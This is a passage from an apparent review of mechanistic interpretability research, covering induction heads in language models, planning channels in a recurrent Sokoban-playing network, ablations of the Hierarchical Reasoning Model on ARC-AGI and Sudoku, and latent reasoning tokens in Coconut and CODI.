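This experiment did not remove induction heads completely. One strong prefix-matching head still gradually formed, and a weak version of the mechanism might be enough as a stepping stone. Accuracy was also low. The main comparison used only one training run of each kind, though a larger pair of models and two further runs showed similar trends.

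Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite by mixing repeated random sequences into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. This increased induction-head activity but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. Removing the top induction heads still hurt performance more than removing random ones, as it had in Yin and Steinhardt's first round of ablations. It hurt most in the models trained only on natural text, so the repeated sequences had not made the models depend more on induction activity.

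### What is left of the original claim

Researchers draw two different lessons from this work. *Position*, which argues for studying mechanisms during training, calls induction heads a success story because later studies confirmed their link to in-context learning throughout training and in different settings. It cites Yin and Steinhardt as showing that models rely less on induction heads as they memorise tasks in their weights. But Yin and Steinhardt did not test memorisation, and function vector heads still infer the task from the examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt presented their results as challenging the prevailing view that induction heads drive few-shot learning.

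The first lesson is right about copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Removing the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a built-in copying component formed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, as expected if these heads are for copying.

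Even for copying, the heads that researchers identify are only part of the mechanism. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that five known induction heads accounted for 60.8% of a model's improvement on repeated random text. A wider group of heads accounted for nearly all of it, although most of the additional heads had almost no effect individually. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that removing the MLP in the same layer as the strongest induction head could hurt copying at least as much as removing the head.

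The evidence still supports the claim that induction heads are a main part of how language models copy repeated text, and that learning to copy causes most of the sudden rise in the token-loss difference. It does not support the stronger claim that induction heads, as Olsson and colleagues defined them, do most of the few-shot learning in large models.

Olsson and colleagues had also suggested that similar heads could match meanings instead of exact tokens, and later evidence has supported this idea better. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters as they labeled sentences with invented words, for example "bar" for complaints and "foo" for pleasant remarks. At each label, heads in the middle layers record what kind of sentence came before it. Later heads, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend to labels whose record matches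 the new sentence and copy them. An induction head uses the same two steps, but it matches exact tokens instead of the kind of sentence.

They tested the readers by activation patching. In Qwen3-4B, copying the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with the opposite answer reproduced 60% of the difference between the two prompts. Patching reproduced about half of the difference in Llama-3.2-3B and all of it in SmolLM3-3B. In another family of models, copying repeated labels appeared first in training and matching by kind appeared last. The smallest model in that family never developed readers or learned the task.

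One could therefore keep the original claim by counting every head that matches and copies as an induction head. That would make the claim much less precise, and it still would not cover tasks whose answer is not in the prompt. A model that sees "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" cannot copy "Cairo" from the prompt. Gao and Gao studied only two-way labelling of short sentences, where the right label is always in the prompt.

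The function vector account is incomplete too. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined prompts in which every sum is one too high and found heads that carry the instruction to add one. In Llama 2 7B, none of these heads were among the function vector heads that Todd and colleagues identified.

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some candidate function vector heads push the model away from the right answer. Removing these heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all three models tested, on both kinds of number rules. In one of these six combinations of model and rule, removing the helpful heads lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 0.25 nats, removing the harmful heads raised it by 0.29 nats, and removing both groups barely changed it.

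An ablation can therefore show no effect even when the individual heads have strong effects. This might also apply to Yin and Steinhardt's result for induction heads. Gao and Gao found that, in Llama-3.2-3B, the heads with the highest scores on a standard induction test hindered the readers, and removing those heads made the model favour the right label more strongly.

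## A Sokoban player that solves more levels when made to wait

The gains in the previous cases came from training. Here the trained network's parameters are fixed, yet it solves more puzzles if it has to wait before its first move.

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. The levels used here have four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 grid with walls around the edge.

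In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, which makes moves more likely if they lead to rewards. The network received rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and a small penalty for every step. Unlike many earlier systems for such games, it had no model of the game and no search procedure for trying out moves in one.

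It does have a memory, called the hidden state, which it carries from one step to the next. The memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, in three layers of 32. Each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The layers update these numbers with 3 × 3 filters, so each square's new value depends on the values there and at neighbouring squares. The network runs through its three layers three times for every move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of ordinary test levels.

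### The gain from waiting

Guez and colleagues made trained networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level. On levels of medium difficulty, this raised the success rate by about 5%, averaged over five networks and 5,000 levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve.

Guez and colleagues selected as medium levels those that another network had failed to solve in ten attempts with its memory reset at every step. One would therefore most expect memory to matter on these levels.

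In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own version with 1.29 million parameters and found a similar gain. They also adapted it to boards of other sizes and tested it on levels from a Sokoban website, with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 waiting steps.

| Levels | Solved without waiting | Best result | Waiting steps for the best result |
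|---|---|---|---|
| Medium difficulty | 76.6% | About 81% | 6 |
| Dimitri & Yorick (61 levels) | 86.9% | 93.4% | 2 |
| Sokogen (78 levels) | 37.2% | 43.6% | 4 |
| Simple Sokoban (61 levels) | 55.7% | 62.3% | 16 |
| Howard's third set (40 levels) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| XSokoban (40 levels) | 2.5% | 5.0% | 128 |

Only the first row is strong evidence of a gain. In the other rows, the best result is the highest of eight settings, so it could not have been lower than the result without waiting, and it is higher by five levels at most. More waiting does not always help. On medium levels, the gain shrank slightly between 6 and 16 steps, and the network solved one website level with up to 16 waiting steps but failed it with 32 or more.

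### What behaviour could not settle

During the wait, neither the board nor the parameters change. Only the hidden state does, so whatever explains the gain has to happen there.

Guez and colleagues proposed that the network had learned to plan and used the extra steps to improve its plan. They deliberately defined planning by behaviour. A planner should cope with new situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time, and their network did all three. They asked whether a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should be ruled out as a planner because of how it works inside.

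But a behavioural definition doesn't establish what is in the hidden state, and waiting could help even if the network has no plan. The memory starts out blank, and perhaps it just needs a few steps to reach the range of values that the rest of the network usually receives. Or the network might rely on heuristics, learned rules of thumb that take several steps to combine information from distant parts of the board.

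Taufeeque and colleagues found that waiting helped more on levels with longer solutions. On levels that the network solved only after waiting, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. This looks like a player acting before it has worked out the consequences, but a half-settled memory might also hurt performance more on hard levels. They argued against the heuristics explanation by pointing out that the network has a shortcut that sends information across the whole board at once. A ResNet, which has no memory, combined information from a wider area in each pass and still played Sokoban worse. They called this weak evidence.

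The player also sometimes walked in a circle back to its starting square without touching a box. This "pacing" loses points but gives the network more steps of computation before it pushes a box. Most of the 13,702 cycles recorded on medium levels started within the first five steps, and making the player wait six steps removed about 75% of these early cycles.

They then replaced individual cycles with waiting steps of the same length. In at least 60% of cases, the player went on to make the same moves for at least 30 steps, so the cycles mattered mostly for the time they took, not the walking. It is harder to say whether the network paces *in order to* gain time, because a probe could barely detect from the hidden state whether the player was in a cycle.

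### Reading the plan and changing it

If the network plans, its hidden state should contain the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on that state to predict, for each square, which direction the player would next push a box from there, if at all. On medium levels, the probe reached an F1 score of about 84%, and it could predict many pushes about 50 steps in advance.

To test whether the network uses this information, they edited the hidden state until the probe gave a different answer. Adding a fixed amount made the player move at random, so they made the smallest change that worked. With *h* for the activations at a square, *p* for the probe's weights and α for the score they wanted the probe to give, the edited activations were

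*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / ‖*p*‖²) · max(0, α − *h* · *p*)

Edits of this kind often made the player follow the new direction. In a nearly empty level, the edits imposed a roundabout route for four steps. When the edits stopped, the network produced a shorter plan and followed it.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network represents a plan and acts on it. They were much less sure that it *searches*, by which they meant considering many plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They found no sign that it represents several plans at once or assigns a value to each.

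The same kind of probe scored 84.5% on the ResNet, which computes its plan from scratch at every step and cannot benefit from waiting. Having a plan is therefore not enough to explain the gain from waiting. The explanation must also include how the plan improves while the player stands still.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained two probes on the hidden state of their own version of the network, one to predict future pushes and the other to predict the player's future movements. As a control, they trained the same probes on the raw board. These did far worse, so the original probes were not computing the plan themselves.

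They then drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board and watched them change. Arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often for several boxes at once. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor to a nearby target. This would have blocked the corridor and left the player no way to get behind the box. Within a few passes through the network, the arrows switched to a longer route that worked.

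When Bush and colleagues forced the player to wait for five steps, the F1 score of the predictions rose steadily over the 15 passes. But this score measures how well the arrows match what the player eventually does, so it would also rise if the memory were settling on a bad decision. It needs to be read together with the higher success rate.

Their interventions had a better control than the earlier ones. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the player then solved the level the long way. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

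| Layer edited | Player takes the long path | Same, random directions | Box takes the long route | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions did surprisingly well, but their success varied widely, with standard deviations of over 30 points for the player's path. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the player avoid it. The result for boxes in the third layer is the most convincing, because random edits there almost never worked.

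Bush and colleagues also compared 50 copies of the network saved early in training. The better the probes could decode a copy's plan, the more that copy gained from five waiting steps. As with the timing of induction heads, some other improvement could have caused both.

### Channels that store future moves

The probes showed what the hidden state contains but not how the network computes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined all 96 channels and found that they could read the plan without a probe. One channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the player will push a box to the right. They classified 59 channels as path channels, which hold future movements of the boxes, the player or both. The other 37 store the next move or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

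They tested this division by erasing what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps. The network could still recompute those channels from the latest view of the board, so the erasure removed only their long-term contents.

| Channels erased | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second row is a control in which equal numbers of channels were erased, since erasing more would be expected to do more damage. The path channels still mattered about four times as much.

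They also edited channels to make the player take a different move.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box movement, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Player-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Player movement, using a probe | 20.7% |

The first row is weak evidence about planning, because those channels carry a decision the network has already made. For boxes, the channels score about four points higher than the probes, and each score is uncertain by two or three points. The player's channels score lower partly because the test included moves where the player pushes a box, and the channels have no effect during those moves.

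The more important finding is about the filters that connect the channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 5. The plan is to push right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. Filters that read the board start by activating the "push right" channel at square 1, because the box is there, and at square 4, because the target is next to it. Two extension filters then complete the plan from both ends. One copies activation one square to the right, from 1 to 2, and the other copies it one square to the left, from 4 to 3.

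Other filters let a path turn by copying activation into the channel for another direction. They are weaker, so a path normally continues straight until something stops it. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which keep a path from running through them. Where two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other and only the stronger one remains. When the team removed the connections that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

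The competition applies only to plans for roughly the next ten steps. Separate channels store later pushes, so the network can plan to push one box rightward across a square and later push another box downward across it.

### A plan that the network abandons

Taufeeque and colleagues traced one plan as it formed on a 20 × 20 board. Activation first spread forward from the box and backward from the target. The path from the target soon reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. It continued straight because the filters for straight paths are stronger, and the competition between directions suppressed the turn.

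Going straight was the wrong choice. The path came to a wall, turned, and ran into a second wall, where the activation became strongly negative. The same filters that extend a path also pass negative values along it, so the path began to disappear from its far end back towards the junction. Once the straight path had weakened enough, the turn at the junction became active instead. The path then grew along this new route until it met the one coming from the box.

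To test whether the negative values caused this, the team made them positive at the second wall. The network then kept the bad path, and its final plan went through the wall, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

They repeated this kind of edit on examples from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The edit kept the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels, but only 48.9% for the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels that they had not filtered out, such as the competition between directions.

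Understanding the mechanism also suggested a way to fix a failure on boards much larger than those used in training. On these boards, activation faded after 10 to 15 squares, so long paths never joined up. Multiplying the filters that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve a 40 × 40 version of the level just described and raised the largest zigzag level it could solve from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. With a factor of 1.4, however, the plan on the 40 × 40 board got stuck in a loop.

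### How much this explains

These results make settling look less like a rival explanation. The hidden state does settle during the wait, but the settling consists of paths growing, meeting or disappearing. This takes time because each filter moves activation by only one square, and a wrong turn takes extra time to undo. That would explain why waiting helps most on levels with long solutions.

The evidence that removing bad paths causes the gain is still indirect. A direct test would block only that removal, as in the edits at the walls, and then measure whether waiting still raises the success rate. None of the experiments described here did this. Heuristics may also account for part of the gain. Later in training, waiting became less useful on medium levels and more useful on hard ones, and the 2024 paper suggests that the network had learned better heuristics for the medium ones.

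Much of the network is also unexplained. Of its 96 channels, 21 have no label. Nobody has worked out how the network decides when to leave one box and push another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension filters in four more networks trained from different random seeds, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run. But these networks all had the same architecture and played the same game.

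Whether the network *plans* depends on the definition. It clearly does by Guez and colleagues' behavioural standard, and it has a plan in the 2024 paper's sense of a sequence of intended actions. Under Bush and colleagues' stricter definition, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The interventions provide good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. As for evaluation, the network does reject paths that run into walls, and the arrows in the corridor level suggest that it can detect subtler problems.

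The network seems to choose the path that connects first rather than compare complete plans by how good they are. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished paths in its hidden state, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7. When each needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer path. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network usually finds short routes because they connect first, so it doesn't have to measure their length.

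The 2025 paper nevertheless describes the network as a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning, and interprets the strength of activation along a path as a kind of value. That interpretation is a stretch, because the training reward included a penalty for each step and the activation strength doesn't reflect it. "Search" is easier to defend now than in 2024, since the network has been shown to extend alternative paths and drop those that fail, though it searches for a route that works, with only a rough preference for better ones.

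*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) reported a narrower ability in chess, where a network represents moves a few steps ahead. Bush and colleagues note that this work did not investigate a wider capacity to plan. Looking ahead along one promising line could improve a chess player's next move even if the player never revised or abandoned plans, as the Sokoban player does.

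## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its brain-inspired design

Nobody designed the Sokoban network to extend and abandon plans, and researchers discovered only years later that it did. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), by contrast, has a mechanism that its developers built in deliberately, and they credited it with the model's scores before anyone had tested whether it was responsible.

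Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, reported that a network with only 27 million parameters scored 40.3% (41% in some accounts) on ARC-AGI-1. Each task in this benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. (These scores are now history: by October 2025, a system built on the language model Grok-4 had already reached 79.6% on the same benchmark, according to a comparison by Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*.)

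The baseline, an ordinary transformer of the same size, scored 21%. Wang and colleagues, mostly at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, credited the gain to HRM's two brain-inspired modules, one slow and one fast. But HRM also had a new procedure for revising its answers, so the comparison changed two things at once, a problem Lipton and Steinhardt had warned about.

### How the model works

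HRM keeps two hidden states. A fast module updates the low-level state *z*_L using the input *x*, and a slow module updates the high-level state *z*_H using the result:

*z*_L ← *f*_L(*z*_L, *z*_H, *x*), twice per cycle

*z*_H ← *f*_H(*z*_H, *z*_L), once per cycle

Two cycles make one pass, and the model then reads its answer from *z*_H. Both modules are four-layer transformers of identical design.

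Wang and colleagues argued that higher areas of the brain work slowly and guide faster, lower ones. Ordinary recurrent networks tend to settle early, so further steps achieve little. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), each slow update should give the fast module a new problem to work on before it stalls.

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse brain, using the participation ratio (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of the activity along independent directions. If activity varies equally in *k* directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is *k*. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was 90 for the slow state and 30 for the fast one, while in an untrained copy it was about 41 for both. The mouse cortex shows a similar difference between higher and lower areas. The comparison with the untrained copy shows that the difference in HRM came from training, but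 not that HRM needs this difference to solve puzzles. Wang and colleagues called the evidence correlational.

Three other parts of the recipe have nothing to do with the two speeds:

- **The outer loop.** HRM can feed its hidden states into another pass, up to 16 passes in all. During training, the algorithm compares the answer with the right one after every pass and adjusts the parameters each time. A learned halting signal decides when to move on to another puzzle.
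- **Task augmentation.** HRM trains on about 1,000 variants of each task, with the grids rotated, flipped or recoloured. At test time it solves 1,000 variants, reverses the changes and submits the two most common answers.
- **Puzzle identifiers.** HRM never sees a task's examples together. It receives one input grid and an identifier for the task and variant, and has to learn during training which rule goes with which identifier. Its training data therefore include the example pairs of the evaluation tasks, though not the test answers.

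### ARC Prize's tests

In August 2025 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It reports a score of 32% on 100 hidden tasks, 9 points below the public score. However, the two sets may differ in difficulty, and a sample of 100 tasks has a standard error of nearly 5 points. ARC Prize would have expected 10% or less from a model that had merely overfitted the public tasks. The gain was real, but it was still unclear which part of the recipe had produced it.

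| What ARC Prize changed | Result on the public tasks |
|---|---|
| Replaced both modules with an ordinary transformer of equal size | Within about 5 points of HRM, and equal to it with a single pass |
| Allowed one refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Trained with up to 16 passes instead of one, but used only one at test | More than 15 points higher |
| Trained only on the evaluation tasks' examples | 31% instead of 41% |
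| Used 300 variants per task instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

The transformer result is the strongest evidence against the brain-inspired explanation, because the experiment removed the two modules and kept the rest. The transformer is an imperfect control, though, because HRM's six calls to four-layer modules amount to 24 layers of computation per pass, whereas a transformer uses each of its layers once. The remaining 5-point gap may therefore come from extra computation rather than the two speeds. ARC Prize also did not tune the transformer's settings. However, giving HRM more fast or slow steps lowered its score, so extra computation does not always help.

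The third row of the table shows that the outer loop helps mostly by changing what the model learns, since most of the benefit remains when the trained model runs without refining its answer. In the Sokoban player, by contrast, the extra steps improved the result while the parameters stayed fixed.

*Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found further evidence that repetition matters more than hierarchy. A transformer that ran the same four layers eight times scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, while one that used the same amount of computation on 32 separate layers scored 23.75%. The second model had eight times as many parameters to fit to a small dataset, so overfitting may explain part of the difference.

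ARC Prize concluded from the 31% result that HRM mostly learns the specific tasks it will face, by fitting their example pairs. Training on some of the 400 evaluation tasks may still have helped with others, and ARC Prize did not have time to train on each one separately. Asked about the identifiers, HRM's developers said they had tried showing the model a task's examples instead. They said this worked well on larger datasets of the same kind, but identifiers did much better on the small ARC set. ARC Prize did not repeat that comparison.

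### Simpler models, and a use for slow states

The most successful challenge to HRM was Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), introduced in *Less is More*. TRM is smaller than HRM, with one two-layer network and 5 to 7 million parameters. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus on which HRM scored 55.0%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau kept the two states but dropped the biological explanation for them, interpreting *z*_H as the current answer and *z*_L as the intermediate reasoning used to produce the next one. A model with only one state would have to store both in that state.

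| Version, on Sudoku-Extreme | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| With separate networks for the two states | 82.4% |
| With seven states | 77.6% |
| With one state | 71.9% |
| With HRM's shortened gradient | 56.5% |

The last row accounts for nearly all of TRM's advantage. To save memory, HRM computes its gradient through only the last fast and the last slow update. Wang and colleagues justified this shortcut by assuming that the states have reached a fixed point, where further updates don't change them. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM's states were still changing when training applied the shortcut, and computed the gradient through a whole cycle instead.

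TRM inherited the task identifiers. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, gave a trained TRM the wrong identifier for every task, and its accuracy fell from 40% to zero. This is expected, since nothing else in the input indicates which rule to apply. They also found that the model scored 38.25% after its first recursion step and 40.5% after its fourth.

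It took longer to establish whether two states are useful at all. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and doubled the layers of the fast one, and the resulting model did about as well as HRM in less than half the running time. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a recurrent transformer with one state slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku. These results are compatible with TRM's loss of 15 points when it had only one state, because HRM was easy to match and even the one-state TRM beat it.

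Rodrigues and Kang also tested the supposed division of labour. On Sudoku, the slow state did hold the developing solution. On mazes, replacing the fast state with one from another maze destroyed 43–56% of valid paths from the fourth pass on, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the final readout. The modules therefore don't have fixed roles as planner and worker.

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) revives part of the original idea in another form. Its model has one state, but each number in it is a running average of the network's outputs. Some numbers change completely at every step and others change slowly, and the model reads its answer only from the slower half. The model's final accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme was 91.2%. When all the numbers changed at one intermediate speed, accuracy fell to 81.9%. Without averaging, the model solved 99.3%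 of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones.

So different speeds can help after all. Glass and colleagues argue that the slow path prevents overfitting. This explanation fits the gap between training and test scores and does not require abstract planning. The benefit may also depend on the task. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) varied the design choices one at a time across six domains and found that explicit hierarchy helped in only some domains.

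In May 2026, Sapient Intelligence (2026) launched HRM-Text, a language model with 1 billion parameters that runs two nested modules in hidden states before it writes anything. Sapient reports a score of 56.2% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, after training on 40 billion tokens, and still credits a brain-like separation of reasoning from language. But The Indian Express' *What is HRM-Text, a new frontier-level AI model built from scratch* describes several other changes. The developers trained only on pairs of instructions and responses, scored whole responses, and added a new normalization method to keep the loops stable, so the benchmark results can't show how much of the efficiency comes from the hierarchy.

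### The guessing account

None of this explains what HRM does while it solves a puzzle. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tracked its hidden state from pass to pass on Sudoku and found three odd things.

HRM could fail on puzzles with a single empty cell. When one row or one cell was blank, it kept the right answer only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes found the solution and then changed it. Ren and Liu attributed this to the fixed-point assumption. HRM had trained on extremely hard puzzles and had little training in keeping a solved grid unchanged.

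It also solved hard puzzles suddenly. Averaged over many puzzles, the error fell smoothly with each pass. On a single puzzle it typically dropped a little, stayed flat for many passes and then went to zero almost at once. (Ren and Liu call this "grokking", although it happens while a trained model works on one puzzle and not during training.)

The hidden state sometimes settled at a false fixed point, where the answer was wrong but no longer changed. On one puzzle, Ren and Liu started the model from many different hidden states. It finished in one or two passes when it started near the true solution, but stayed stuck for many passes or for good when it started near the false one. They also counted the repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes of the answers. This count rose slightly on the way from the false point to the true one before falling to zero, so a model that could only reduce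 the count would stay trapped at the false point.

They concluded that HRM guesses, in the sense that it settles on the first fixed point it reaches, whether or not that point is correct. If so, better guesses and more guesses should both help. To improve the guesses, they added easier copies of the training puzzles with some of the blanks filled in. To get more guesses, they relabelled the digits of each test puzzle in nine ways, or ran ten saved copies of the model from the later half of training. They then took a majority vote among the runs in which the halting signal indicated success.

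| Changes to HRM | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Easier training puzzles | 59.9% |
| Ten saved copies | 64.2% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% |
| Saved copies and relabelled digits | 85.4% |
| All three | 96.9% |

### How far the 96.9% supports it

Training on easier puzzles is the most specific test. Ren and Liu predicted that practice on nearly finished grids would make solutions stable, and the model stopped failing on easy puzzles. This supports their explanation of those failures, but a model's solutions could be unstable whether or not it guesses on hard puzzles.

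The other two changes raised accuracy much more but are weaker evidence about the mechanism. Voting helps many kinds of model, because errors that differ between runs tend to cancel out. HRM already voted over variants on ARC, and Roye-Azar and colleagues found that the same procedure raised TRM's score from 29.25% to 40%. A model that refined its answers gradually could benefit too. The missing control is to apply the same voting to such a model and compare the gains.

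Ren and Liu's own results on mazes strengthen this objection. HRM usually found the path within the first few passes, and false fixed points rarely caused failures. Yet voting over ten saved copies raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%, a bigger gain than on Sudoku, so voting evidently doesn't need false fixed points to work.

The Sudoku gain is also smaller than the account would predict if attempts were independent guesses. Nine independent attempts, each with a 55% chance of success, would solve over 99.9% of puzzles if the model always recognised a correct answer, but relabelling reached only 73.2%. Attempts at the same puzzle therefore tend to fail together, perhaps because some puzzles have false fixed points that are especially hard to avoid.

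The experiment with different starting states is better evidence than the accuracy gains because it changes the hidden state directly and shows that the outcome depends on it. It supports the existence of false fixed points more strongly than it supports describing HRM as "guessing". Ren and Liu contrast guessing with approaching a solution gradually, but a systematic search can also make no visible progress until it reaches the right branch. Wang and colleagues had thought that HRM's intermediate Sudoku grids looked like a search with backtracking.

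Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as refining its solution step by step, but their evidence consists largely of averages over many puzzles, such as a steady rise in the share of correct cells. Ren and Liu also saw smooth averages, which many sudden solutions at different times would produce, so the two accounts may be compatible.

A model can also reach this accuracy by running longer instead of making more guesses. Glass and colleagues ran their model for 64 passes instead of 16, with one attempt at each puzzle and no vote, and it solved 96.7% of Sudoku-Extreme.

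## Latent reasoning tokens and the claim of parallel search

HRM does its intermediate work in hidden states, while language models usually write theirs out as a chain of thought before the answer. For each word of that text, the model computes a hidden state (a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small), converts it into probabilities for all the words in its vocabulary, and picks one. Only the chosen word becomes the next input.

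*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, December 2024) introduced a method called Coconut. The model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, without choosing a word, and repeats this several times before answering in words. The vectors it feeds back are called latent tokens.

A model learns to use latent tokens in stages. It first trains on complete written solutions. Then one latent token replaces the first written step, two replace the first two steps, and so on until no written steps are left. The loss covers only the remaining text, so no training target specifies what a latent token should contain.

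Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories. A small example would be: "Tom is a dax. Tom is a wug. Every dax is a fep. Every wug is a blick. Every blick is a zorp. Every gork is a fep. Is Tom a zorp or a gork?" Real ProsQA questions contain many more statements and take three to six steps. Guessing between the two answers gives 50% accuracy.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) replicated the gain with two pretrained language models. They also tested CODI, a related method that trains a model on written and latent reasoning at the same time and brings the hidden states of the two closer together at a key token.

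| ProsQA accuracy | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| Written reasoning | 74.2% | 95.2% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| CODI | 81.6% | 99.0% |

### Searching several paths at once

Hao and colleagues proposed that Coconut models do a breadth-first search, which follows all paths from the start one step at a time. In the example, a model that writes its reasoning must start with either "Tom is a dax" or "Tom is a wug". If it picks dax, it gets to fep and can go no further. A latent token could represent dax and wug together, because it doesn't have to be a particular word. The next could represent fep and blick, and the third would reach zorp.

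Their evidence came from making a trained model switch to written text after one or two latent tokens. In one puzzle, the most probable category after one latent token was "lempus", at 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", on a different branch, at 0.87. The model had apparently kept track of other branches while lempus ranked highest.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, then proved that a transformer with only two layers can search like this. Let *V*_c be the set of everything reachable from the start in at most *c* steps, and give each item *v* its own vector **u**_v, with all these vectors at right angles and of length 1. Their construction makes the *c*-th latent token equal to

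**t**_c = (1/√|*V*_c|) · Σ **u**_v, summed over all *v* in *V*_c

The first layer brings the two terms of each "is a" statement together in one place. In the second layer, the current latent token attends to the statements whose first term it already contains, and adds their second terms. The model then removes noise and equalises the weights. After three steps in the example, the latent token combines six vectors, for Tom, dax, wug, fep, blick and zorp. Its inner product is 1/√6 (about 0.41) with zorp's vector and 0 with gork's, so the model answers zorp.

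The number of latent tokens needed is at most the length of the longest shortest path in the graph. In the best known method for written reasoning in a transformer of fixed depth, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of categories. Zhu and colleagues left open whether written reasoning needs that many steps.

The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. One task can have several solutions, as with the networks that learned modular addition by the clock or the pizza method. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) partly addresses this gap by analysing how a simplified two-layer transformer learns graph search. The strength with which the model follows individual links stays bounded during training, so it keeps some weight on several branches instead of putting it all on one. Finding out whether GPT-2 does anything like this on ProsQA requires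 examining GPT-2 itself.

### Stopping early

If the latent tokens carry out the search, a model that must answer before producing them should do badly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by inserting the marker that ends latent reasoning after zero to five of the usual six tokens. For comparison, they cut written reasoning short by whole steps. The table gives the average share of its reasoning that a model needed before its answer stopped changing. PrOntoQA is an older set of similar puzzles with fewer false trails, and GSM8k-Aug is a set of arithmetic word problems.

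| | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA, GPT-2 Small | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| ProsQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| PrOntoQA, GPT-2 Small | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| PrOntoQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
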